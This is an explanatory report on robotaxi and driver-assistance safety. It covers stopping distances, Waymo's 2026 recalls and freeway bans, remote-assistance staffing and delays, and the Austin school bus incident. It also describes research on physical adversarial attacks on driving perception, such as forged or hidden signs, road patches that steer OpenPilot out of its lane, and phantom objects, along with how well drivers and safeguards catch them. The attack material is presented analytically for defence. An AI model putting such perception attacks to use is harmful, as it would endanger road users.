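Suppose a false scene hides an obstacle until the car is close. The car needs one second to recognise the obstacle and apply the brakes, then slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If v is the speed, t the delay, a the braking rate and m the car's mass, then:

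stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

kinetic energy = ½ × m × v²

| Two-tonne car | 25 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 11 m | 29 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 8 m | 53 m |
| Total stopping distance | 19 m | 82 m |
| Kinetic energy before braking | 125 kJ | 844 kJ |
| Result if the obstacle is 40 m away | Stops 21 m short | Hits it at about 58 mph |

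The faster car is travelling at 2.6 times the speed of the slower one but has 6.8 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Braking also slows it little, because it travels 29 of the 40 metres before the brakes act and loses only 7 mph over the remaining 11.

Keeping a car on slow streets gives every other safeguard more time to work, but it does not make the car less likely to misread its surroundings. City streets have more signs, signals and crossings per mile than freeways, so the car has more opportunities to misread something. They also have more pedestrians, and a car can kill a pedestrian at 25 mph.

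### Withdrawing a fleet within hours

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car perceived the water correctly, but its planner did not treat it as a reason to stop, so an operating limit that depended on detecting floods would not have helped.

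Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA confirmed that all 3,791 affected vehicles had the restriction by April 20. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company was still developing the permanent remedy when it submitted its report on May 6.

Waymo could act this quickly because it owns every car and had no customers or dealers to notify. A carmaker has less control over cars it has sold.

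The April limits may have been too narrow. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and SFist (2026) also linked the suspension to cars driving into flooded areas. A forecast can show which city is at risk but not which underpass will flood. An operator that relies on forecasts has to close far more road than will flood, or accept that some cars will reach the water.

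It is easier to keep vehicles away from forged signs because the signs stay in one place. Suppose 20 robotaxis an hour pass a forged sign that fools one in ten of them. The sign would fool 48 cars over 24 hours, but only four if the operator closed the street to its fleet after two hours.

However, the operator can't respond until someone notices the attack. A flooded car is easy to notice, but a car that drives 10 mph too fast past a forged sign may draw no complaints.

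### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). A year later, its cars used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

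The incidents on those freeways show what a fleet does when it misjudges a scene and how long it can take for anyone to restrict it. They were not attacks, as the cones and closure signs were real and nobody had altered them to mislead a car. The spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn dates come from Waymo's later recall filing, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

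| Incidents | Restriction that followed | Time from the first incident |
|---|---|---|
| Six entries into roadworks in Phoenix, April 11 and 19 | Waymo limited freeway driving after a review that began on April 20 | At least nine days |
| Seven cars in closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 18 | Waymo restricted freeway driving after a meeting on May 19 | About one day |
| Eight closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6, and three on November 9 | California barred driverless freeway operation on November 11 | Up to six weeks |

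In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into roadworks. An attack that hid the signs could have had the same result. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have blocked the ramps in its map, and the cars would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo later changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better.

In May, Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo told NHTSA that its system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better perception would address only the failure to recognise the zone.

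The May restriction took effect well before the repair. Waymo reported the recall on June 12 (NHTSA, 2026), and new software reached the cars between June 16 and June 29. The recall covered the 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The software was meant to recognise roadworks more reliably, give them more priority and slow the car when it detected that it might be in them. Most of these improvements still required the car to detect the roadworks.

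Waymo told the regulator that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, while Sataua reports that rides returned gradually from late July. Both dates may be right if Waymo first drove on freeways without paying passengers.

Waymo released an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars still entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

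The DMV also cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, but the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as November 5. Either this happened twice, with the earlier event among the eight in the filing, or one of the dates is wrong.

In the other incident behind the order, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that driverless freeway operation posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applies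 to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing.

Waymo itself paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported the pause on November 17, six days after California's order took effect. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The interim remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

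In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counted this as the second freeway halt of the year. Waymo's filing also mentions the April restrictions but doesn't specify how many roads or cities they covered.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But in January 2026 Waymo said its human benchmarks were for surface streets, so the comparison may be weak evidence about freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Even a reliable average crash rate would not resolve the DMV's concern about how the cars behave around one kind of scene.

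Deciding to lift a restriction is as important as deciding to impose it. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways almost at once, but let them return with a repair that proved inadequate. An operator that closed a street because of a forged sign could reopen it after checking that the sign was gone. But if the attack worked on signs anywhere, the operator would have to judge whether new software had fixed the weakness, as Waymo had to with roadworks.

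Waymo filed another recall on the same day for a hazard that a geofence can hardly address. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and a collision occurred after something blocked its view of the officer. Officers may direct traffic at any intersection, so Waymo changed the software instead and completed the update on November 6.

### The request to keep cars away from schools

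NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service near schools, and Waymo refused.

The district's proposal had the advantage of not depending on perception. School locations are public, so a map could have kept the cars away whether or not they recognised a bus. Waymo relied on a software update, which every affected vehicle had received by December 10, 2025. The Austin incident in which a remote assistant misjudged a school bus's signals happened the following month.

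In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal. This strengthens the district's case for a restriction, but does not show how many violations a restriction would have prevented. School buses also pick up children on residential streets far from any school. Waymo would have had to keep its cars out of much of the city every morning and afternoon to avoid all those stops.

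### Attacks inside the permitted area

A geofence keeps cars away from hazards outside it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from targeting a street inside it. Robotaxi companies publish their service areas for customers, and attackers can use the same information to find the cars. Restricting a fleet to a smaller area also means its cars pass each sign in that area more often.

Fixed routes give an attacker more attempts. A driverless shuttle on a 20-minute loop passes the same signs 36 times in a 12-hour day.

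The repetition also helps the operator, which has a picture of each sign from 20 minutes earlier. Software could flag a speed limit that changed between two loops, and a person could check both pictures before the shuttle accepted the new limit. An operator with thousands of cars could make the same comparison on busy streets, but would have fewer earlier pictures of quiet ones.

A few convincing false closures could also lead an operator to withdraw from a whole district, so the operator needs a quick way to check whether a hazard is real as well as to close a road.

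### Driver assistance on mapped highways and on any road

A driver-assistance system's manual may describe the roads the company designed it for, but the software will still work on other roads.

A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016 showed the danger of letting drivers use a driver-assistance system on roads it was not designed for. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway. Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for highways with controlled access, where traffic does not cross, but the driver could switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

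General Motors' Super Cruise steers hands-free only on roads the company has already mapped. The car checks its position against the stored map to determine whether the feature is available, so a false sign or lane line cannot activate it on an unmapped side street. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is less restricted and also works on city streets and through junctions.

A system confined to mapped, controlled-access highways would not have been steering in the places where researchers demonstrated these three attacks on Teslas. Keen put its stickers at an intersection, McAfee altered a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the Ben-Gurion team showed its false stop sign beside a campus road. To prevent McAfee's attack, the restriction would also have to cover cruise control, which drivers can generally use on any road.

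On a highway with no stop signs on its map, the car can more easily reject a false one. A central barrier usually prevents a false lane from leading the car into oncoming traffic. But an attack can still make the car brake needlessly or follow a wrong speed limit, at speeds where it needs 82 metres to stop. This protection also depends on a current map and an accurate position.

General Motors limits its supervised system to highways, while Waymo has withdrawn its driverless cars from them. Highways present fewer kinds of scene to misread, which suits a supervised system, but the driver has less time to correct each mistake. A driverless car can stop in a much shorter distance on city streets, but those streets contain nearly every type of sign, signal and marking that researchers have learned to forge.

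## What remote staff can and cannot catch

A robotaxi operating in its permitted area has nobody behind the wheel to correct a misread sign. The most immediate human backup is a remote assistance agent, sometimes on another continent. The agent would recognise many perception attacks, but normally sees a scene only after the car has requested assistance with it.

Much of the public detail comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and he later published their replies together. The first is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

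### From question to answer

The details vary by company, but an exchange typically has five steps:

1. **Doubt.** The software meets a scene that it can't interpret with enough confidence, or a kind of scene for which the company wants a second opinion.
2. **Slowing or stopping.** A Motional car typically makes a controlled stop and requests help. A Waymo car may keep driving while it waits.
3. **Question.** The car sends camera images and a question to an agent. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan.
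4. **Answer.** The agent confirms a fact, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. **Decision.** The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

In one recording Waymo published, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If no answer arrives from remote staff, the vehicle has to operate without their help. Aurora says its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

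Waymo reports in its letter to Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That keeps traffic moving, but it may make remote staff less likely to catch an attack. If the car becomes more confident in a false reading as it approaches a sign, it could resolve the request before anyone has looked at the picture.

### Advice and remote driving

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, in which a distant person controls the vehicle. Its closest equivalent is a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

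Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving.

Network delays are a good reason for such a low limit. At 10 mph a car travels about 4.5 metres per second. If the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.3 seconds to return, the car travels 2.7 metres during those delays, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

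Remote advice and remote driving would also work differently after an attack. Suppose a phantom pedestrian has stopped a car. An adviser can report that the road is clear, but the software may keep the car stopped if it still detects a person. A remote driver might get the car past the phantom, but could also hit something real that the screen did not show.

### How far a car travels while it waits

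*Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives typical one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds between vehicles and remote agents. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

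Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no equivalent threshold for remote advice, where the time a person takes to answer matters much more. Suppose an agent needs five seconds to answer and each message takes 0.15 seconds to travel. At 25 mph the car covers about 60 metres before the answer arrives, only about 3 of them because of the network. Two more seconds of thought would add another 22 metres.

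Remote help suits a car that has already stopped, because a moving car that follows a false lane line could meet oncoming traffic before a remote agent has read its request. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions, which the software handles alone.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little about how well its software drives. May Mobility said companies count interventions in different ways, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections have some merit, but companies could still publish the share of staff answers that turned out to be wrong, and Waymo already measures its agents' correctness.

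Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate these practices and announced plans for a law that would set standards for delays, agents' qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Errors that raise no question

Remote staff may never see the errors a vehicle makes with high confidence. Suppose a car sends a question to a remote agent whenever its confidence in a sign falls below 90%. The agent would see a muddy but genuine sign that scores 70%, but not an altered sign that the car misreads with 98% confidence. Under this rule, staff would see many genuine signs that are hard to read and few successful attacks.

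Waymo's remote agents do not monitor cars between requests, and Tesla's connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them to it. Continuous monitoring would take far more people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. An agent watching 43 cars in turn could give each one about 1.4 seconds a minute.

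At a ratio of one remote agent to about 43 vehicles, the 4,488 driverless vehicles in the November recall that Rivers described would need about 105 agents. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so fewer agents might be enough.

Waymo's school bus violations in autumn 2025 show that a driving error need not involve any uncertainty in the car's software. Waymo told NHTSA that a software release had changed how its cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

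People eventually caught the error by reviewing the fleet's records. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, decided on a software fix on October 30 and finished installing it on November 17. This kind of review could also reveal an attack, but only after many cars had passed the sign.

Remote staff can learn of a confident error sooner if something else contradicts it. A stored map may list a different speed limit, or a passenger may notice that the car is going too fast. Tesla's passengers can request help and talk to remote staff, but this doesn't help when the car is empty.

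Engineers could also program the car to request advice on certain scenes regardless of its confidence. Waymo says its cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed. Remote staff could then see a forged temporary sign, since the car would detect a sign and send a request. This would not help with a hidden stop sign, because the car would not detect anything that triggers a request.

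### The wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin wrongly passed a school bus that had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

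The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked remote assistance whether the bus's signals were active. After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

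All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff argue that the Austin incident casts doubt on this assurance, and they are right, although suggesting a path is different from supplying a fact. Waymo says it designs its software to refuse an unsafe path, and its sensors can detect a cyclist in that path. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car had been unable to determine for itself.

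The more a company trusts its remote agents, the more easily one agent's mistake can overrule a car that was right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the car is 95% sure that the signals are active, which is odds of 19 to 1. If its software assumes that agents answer questions about the signals correctly 99% of the time, a "No" counts 99 to 1 against active signals. The combined odds are 19 to 99, so the car's confidence falls to 16%.

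Waymo has not explained how its software weighs a remote agent's answer against its own detections. To guard against wrong answers, it could let one agent keep a car stopped behind a school bus but require two to agree before it moves. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time, independently, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice they would look at the same pictures, so a dark or blurred image could mislead both. Even so, the second check would add only a few seconds.

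Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff, which Markey objects to, does not explain the mistake. A network delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to have caused it, because the car had already been stopped while three others passed.

The NTSB released this preliminary account on March 3 and did not explain the agent's answer. By September it had not published a probable cause. NHTSA's November inquiry into Waymo's software fix will also look for the causes of the later violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry could show whether wrong answers from agents contributed to any other violations.

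### When many cars ask at once

If 10% of Waymo's February fleet had asked for help at the same moment, 70 agents would have had 300 requests to answer, leaving 230 cars waiting. The last car would have received its answer after 25 seconds if each answer took five seconds, or after five minutes if each took a minute. These times assume that every agent is free and qualified to answer, but Waymo certifies its staff separately for each type of request.

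On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion in some places. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* describes videos of groups of Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections.

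The backlog must have formed because requests arrived in bursts, took much longer than usual or needed agents with a qualification that few had. Even if every one of those 7,000 crossings had produced a request, the average over ten hours would have been about 12 a minute, which a staff of 70 could have handled if each answer took a minute. Waymo mentions a "concentrated spike" but has not published the number of requests or the waiting times.

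Stopped cars can also create more work. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Zoox can intervene earlier because it tracks how busy its agents are and can offer fewer robotaxis or call in more staff. That limits new trips but does little for cars already waiting at an intersection.

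An attacker would struggle to cause this kind of overload with one forged sign. If 20 robotaxis an hour pass the sign, staff receive at most one request every three minutes. Overload is more likely when one event affects a whole district, as the power failure did.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures, so they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and by revising its rules on when they ask for confirmation. This is probably right for a real power failure, given how many signals the cars crossed successfully. But remote staff have fewer chances to notice something false when a company cuts these requests to keep traffic moving.

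### What the companies can fairly claim

Markey's office treats reliance on human helpers as a reason to doubt how autonomous these vehicles are. The companies reply that the vehicle must be able to stay safe without an answer from a human, and that advice mainly helps it continue its journey. This is a good argument for a car that has stopped in a safe place, because an agent's judgement is useful there and the car does not need it within half a second.

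Limiting staff to advice also limits the damage they can do. A tired agent cannot swerve a Waymo car into another lane, and neither can an intruder who takes over the agent's account. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit covered training and procedures but did not measure how often agents recognise a false scene.

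Changing Lanes compares Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. The agents similarly guide vehicles without driving them, but unlike controllers, they don't follow them continuously. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with airline dispatchers for this reason.

Remote staff could contribute more than the companies claim, because one correct answer might protect many cars. Suppose 20 robotaxis an hour pass a forged sign and each has a 5% chance of asking remote staff about it. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one car asks within an hour, and a 95% chance within three. An agent who recognised the forgery could then have the operator close the street to the whole fleet.

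For that to work, the agent would have to report the sign as well as answer the question. Waymo says an agent is typically ready for another vehicle within seconds, which leaves little time to wonder why a sign looks odd. The cars also run the same software, so if one misreads the sign with high confidence, the others may too.

### Caught, delayed or missed

The table assumes a driverless car with no remote driver and an agent who sees clear images.

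| Perception attack | Would an agent hear of it? | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign that is not on the map | Probably not | Nothing |
| Altered speed limit that fits the map | Probably not | Nothing |
| Altered speed limit that conflicts with the map | Possibly | Read the original number, if people still can |
| False lane line | Probably too late | Help once the car has stopped |
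| False stop sign or phantom pedestrian | Possibly, after the car has braked | Identify the fake and shorten the stop |
| False road closure | Quite likely | Suggest a way round, or contact the road authority |

Remote staff have the best chance of catching an attack when the car has slowed down, another source contradicts the camera and the false scene looks wrong to a person. DiffSign's pictures rarely fool people, but Mobileye says people would also misread McAfee's taped speed limit sign. An agent who sees that sign on a screen for a few seconds has less information than a driver who knows the street.

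False closures are the attacks most likely to block traffic. An attacker can use real cones, and a remote agent cannot tell from the picture whether a road crew placed them. The agent may have to leave the car waiting or send it another way while someone checks. Telling the car to drive through would be reckless because the closure could be real, like those behind Waymo's freeway suspensions.

If a phantom stop sign appears on a billboard for half a second, the billboard may be showing an ordinary advertisement again by the time a remote agent sees live images. The agent can then truthfully answer that there is no stop sign, which would let the car move off. But the answer would come too late for a driver behind who had already had to brake.

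## Whether a supervising driver can correct the error in time

Unlike a remote agent, a supervising driver is already in the car, can see the whole road and can brake without waiting for a request from the car. Tesla has relied on this advantage in its replies to researchers. But depending on the attack, the driver has several seconds to respond or less than one.

### From noticing to acting

To correct a car that has misread the road, a driver has to complete four steps:

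1. **Noticing.** The driver sees or feels something odd, such as the wheel turning on a straight road.
2. **Understanding.** The driver works out that the car is making a mistake and is not avoiding something real.
3. **Deciding.** The driver chooses to brake, steer, accelerate or leave the car alone.
4. **Acting.** The driver's hands or feet move, and the car begins to respond.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of lane-centring systems, uses 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time. This is the lower total from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which gives 1.75 seconds from seeing a hazard to recognising it and another 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds.

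At 65 mph, a car travels about 73 metres during a 2.5-second reaction time, then needs another 53 metres to stop under hard braking. About 70% of the reaction time passes before the driver has recognised the problem, so confusion can delay braking more than slow foot movement.

These figures come from ordinary driving, where the driver can see the hazard. During many perception attacks the road looks normal to a person, so the driver cannot notice the error until the car starts to act on it.

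The figures are also for braking. Sato and colleagues assume that drivers take as long to grab the wheel when the car is steering as they normally take to reach for the brake. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### How much time each attack leaves

The table uses an assumed acceleration of 2 metres per second squared after the car reads a false speed limit, and an assumed braking rate of 4 metres per second squared for a phantom. The false-lane figure comes from Sato and colleagues' results.

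| Attack | What the driver may notice | Time before serious danger | Result if the driver acts after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False higher limit in a 25 mph zone | Gentle acceleration | Usually several seconds | Car is in its lane, at 36 mph |
| Hidden stop sign, approached at 30 mph | The car does not slow down | About 1.4 seconds | Car is past the stop line |
| False lane | The car steers to one side | About 0.9 seconds | Car left its lane 1.6 seconds ago |
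| Phantom on a 65 mph road | Sudden braking | None | Car has slowed to 43 mph |

A false speed limit gives the driver the most time to correct the error but the least warning. Gentle acceleration feels normal, and a driver who takes five seconds to act will be doing 47 mph in the 25 mph zone. Even at 36 mph, the car needs twice the braking distance it needed at 25. If a child stepped into the road, the driver could have to brake immediately.

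The driver may be able to read a stop sign that the camera misses, but it is hard to know when to stop trusting the car. A comfortable stop from 30 mph takes about 30 metres and a hard one about 11. A driver who waits until the 30-metre point to see whether the car brakes has 1.4 seconds before even hard braking is too late. A driver whose foot is already over the brake could react in that time.

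Phantom braking is different because the harm begins when the car brakes, so the driver can only cut the braking short. The driver has to rule out a real obstacle before pressing the accelerator. Hesitating is sensible, since accelerating into a real pedestrian would be far worse than slowing for a false one. The driver behind needs to react even more quickly, to avoid a collision.

### A road patch that steers the car out of its lane

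Sato and colleagues were the first to include the driver's reaction time in the definition of a successful attack. Their patch, which resembled a dirty road repair, had to push a car out of its lane before an average driver could respond. They counted an attack that took three seconds as a failure, even if the car then left the road.

The target was OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars. An early version of the study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), assumed a reaction time of 2.3 seconds. In its three highway scenarios, the car left its lane in 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, 1.0 second at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds at 45 mph.

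For the full paper, the researchers raised the limit to 2.5 seconds and the number of scenarios to 80. They used 40 short recordings of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car off course in each, once to the left and once to the right. To succeed, the patch had to move the car far enough sideways to reach the lane line, which meant 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

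Other lane attacks were less reliable. When the team drew false lane lines on roads that already had real ones, 2.5% to 54% of the attacks met the same deadline, depending on the length of the altered area. Keen's stickers, by contrast, worked on a stretch of road without lane lines.

The researchers calculated the 80 results rather than driving a real car over a full-size patch. They added the patch to recorded camera images, worked out how the car would have moved, and adjusted the next images to match. In a separate test, they pointed OpenPilot's own camera at a printed patch on a model road at one-twelfth scale. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had designed for.

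A car can reach the lane line without crashing. If a car that moves 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds keeps the same sideways acceleration, it will be 2 metres from its original path after 1.5 seconds and 5.7 metres after 2.5 seconds. An unusually quick driver might still prevent a crash if the next lane is empty, but an average driver would not react until the car was more than a full lane from its original path.

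The driver could gain time by distrusting the patch before the car reaches it. The team tested this by showing 100 people a series of still images of the approach and asking at each one whether they would take over. Even with the most visible version of the patch, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack took effect. With the two subtler versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean patch.

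The team accepted only people who would leave the system on when the road had no patch. This makes sense for a study of people who use lane centring, but it excludes the most cautious drivers. Clicking through pictures is also a poor substitute for sitting in a moving car. Still, the result suggests that few drivers see a dirty patch of road as a reason to take the wheel.

Sato and colleagues consider 2.5 seconds generous to the driver. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

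### A simulated driver against false distances and lanes

The road-patch study compared the attack's speed with a reaction time, but no real or simulated driver tried to correct the car. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of OpenPilot in a driving simulator with a simulated rule-based driver, automatic emergency braking (AEB) and a check on extreme commands.

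In each run, the car cruised at 50 mph towards slower traffic on a dry highway. There were six scenarios: the vehicle ahead held its speed, sped up, slowed down, stopped suddenly, had another car cut in behind it, or moved aside to reveal a second vehicle.

The researchers did not show the software altered images. They injected false values directly into the outputs of its perception model, using errors that earlier studies had reported for real patches. Every attack therefore fooled the car, and the experiment measured only what the safeguards did next. There were three kinds:

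- A distance attack corrupted the measured gap to the vehicle ahead, so that the car kept closing on it.
- A steering attack changed the curve that the car tried to follow.
- A mixed attack did both.

Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident, which the researchers define as hitting the vehicle ahead, leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle alongside. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented when the driver took 2.5 seconds to react.

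| Safeguards | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| AEB alone, using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB alone, using an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and AEB with corrupted data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

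In mixed attacks, the driver alone did better than the driver combined with AEB. Chen and colleagues attribute this to AEB, which had the highest priority and could override the driver's steering and braking. That conflict is possible, but the results don't isolate its effect, because every combination with AEB also included the command check, which blocks unusually strong acceleration and braking. The driver and the check without AEB prevented only 38% of accidents, and adding AEB raised that figure.

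The researchers then repeated the driver-only runs with six reaction times:

| Reaction time | Distance attack | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 seconds | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 seconds | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 seconds | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 seconds | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Quick reactions helped most against steering attacks, where a driver who reacted in one second prevented nearly twice as many accidents as one who took 3.5 seconds. The share of accidents prevented did not fall steadily as reactions got slower. Each figure comes from about 120 runs, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

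Even a simulated driver who reacted in one second failed to prevent almost half of the accidents in distance attacks. This may be partly because of the rules for when the driver brakes, which include after a collision warning, after unexpected acceleration, or when the gap shrinks to less than a car's length. At a closing speed of 20 mph, a 5-metre gap closes in about half a second, so a driver who waited for the gap to get that short would brake too late.

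A driver watching the road could act sooner than the simulated one. The distance attack begins when the gap is under 80 metres, which at a closing speed of 20 mph leaves up to nine seconds before the collision, so the simulation may underestimate how well an attentive driver would do. Its results are too favourable for an inattentive driver, because the simulated driver never looks away or misjudges the situation and always responds on schedule.

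There are two other reasons to treat the data with caution. OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, so the attack did not necessarily cause every accident in the attacked runs. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. When the driver was the only safeguard against distance attacks, the shares of collisions, lane departures and prevented accidents total 92% instead of 100%. A misprint of 59.17% as 51.17% in the collision rate would explain the missing 8 points. A few other percentages do not match any whole number out of 120 runs, which suggests that the team lost or excluded some runs.

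When the driver, the command check and AEB using corrupted data were all active, halving the road's grip changed little, but on a surface as slippery as ice, the share of steering accidents prevented fell from 47% to 18%.

The team also tried replacing human intervention with a second neural network. This network received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. In distance attacks, it prevented almost all forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside in 66% of those runs, so the network prevented only about a third of accidents overall.

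### When automatic emergency braking helps

In Chen and colleagues' distance attacks, automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented every accident when it used its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the corrupted data. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of independent information. A buyer who knows only that a car has AEB can't tell which result to expect. Chen and colleagues also note that some vehicles switch AEB off when driver assistance is on.

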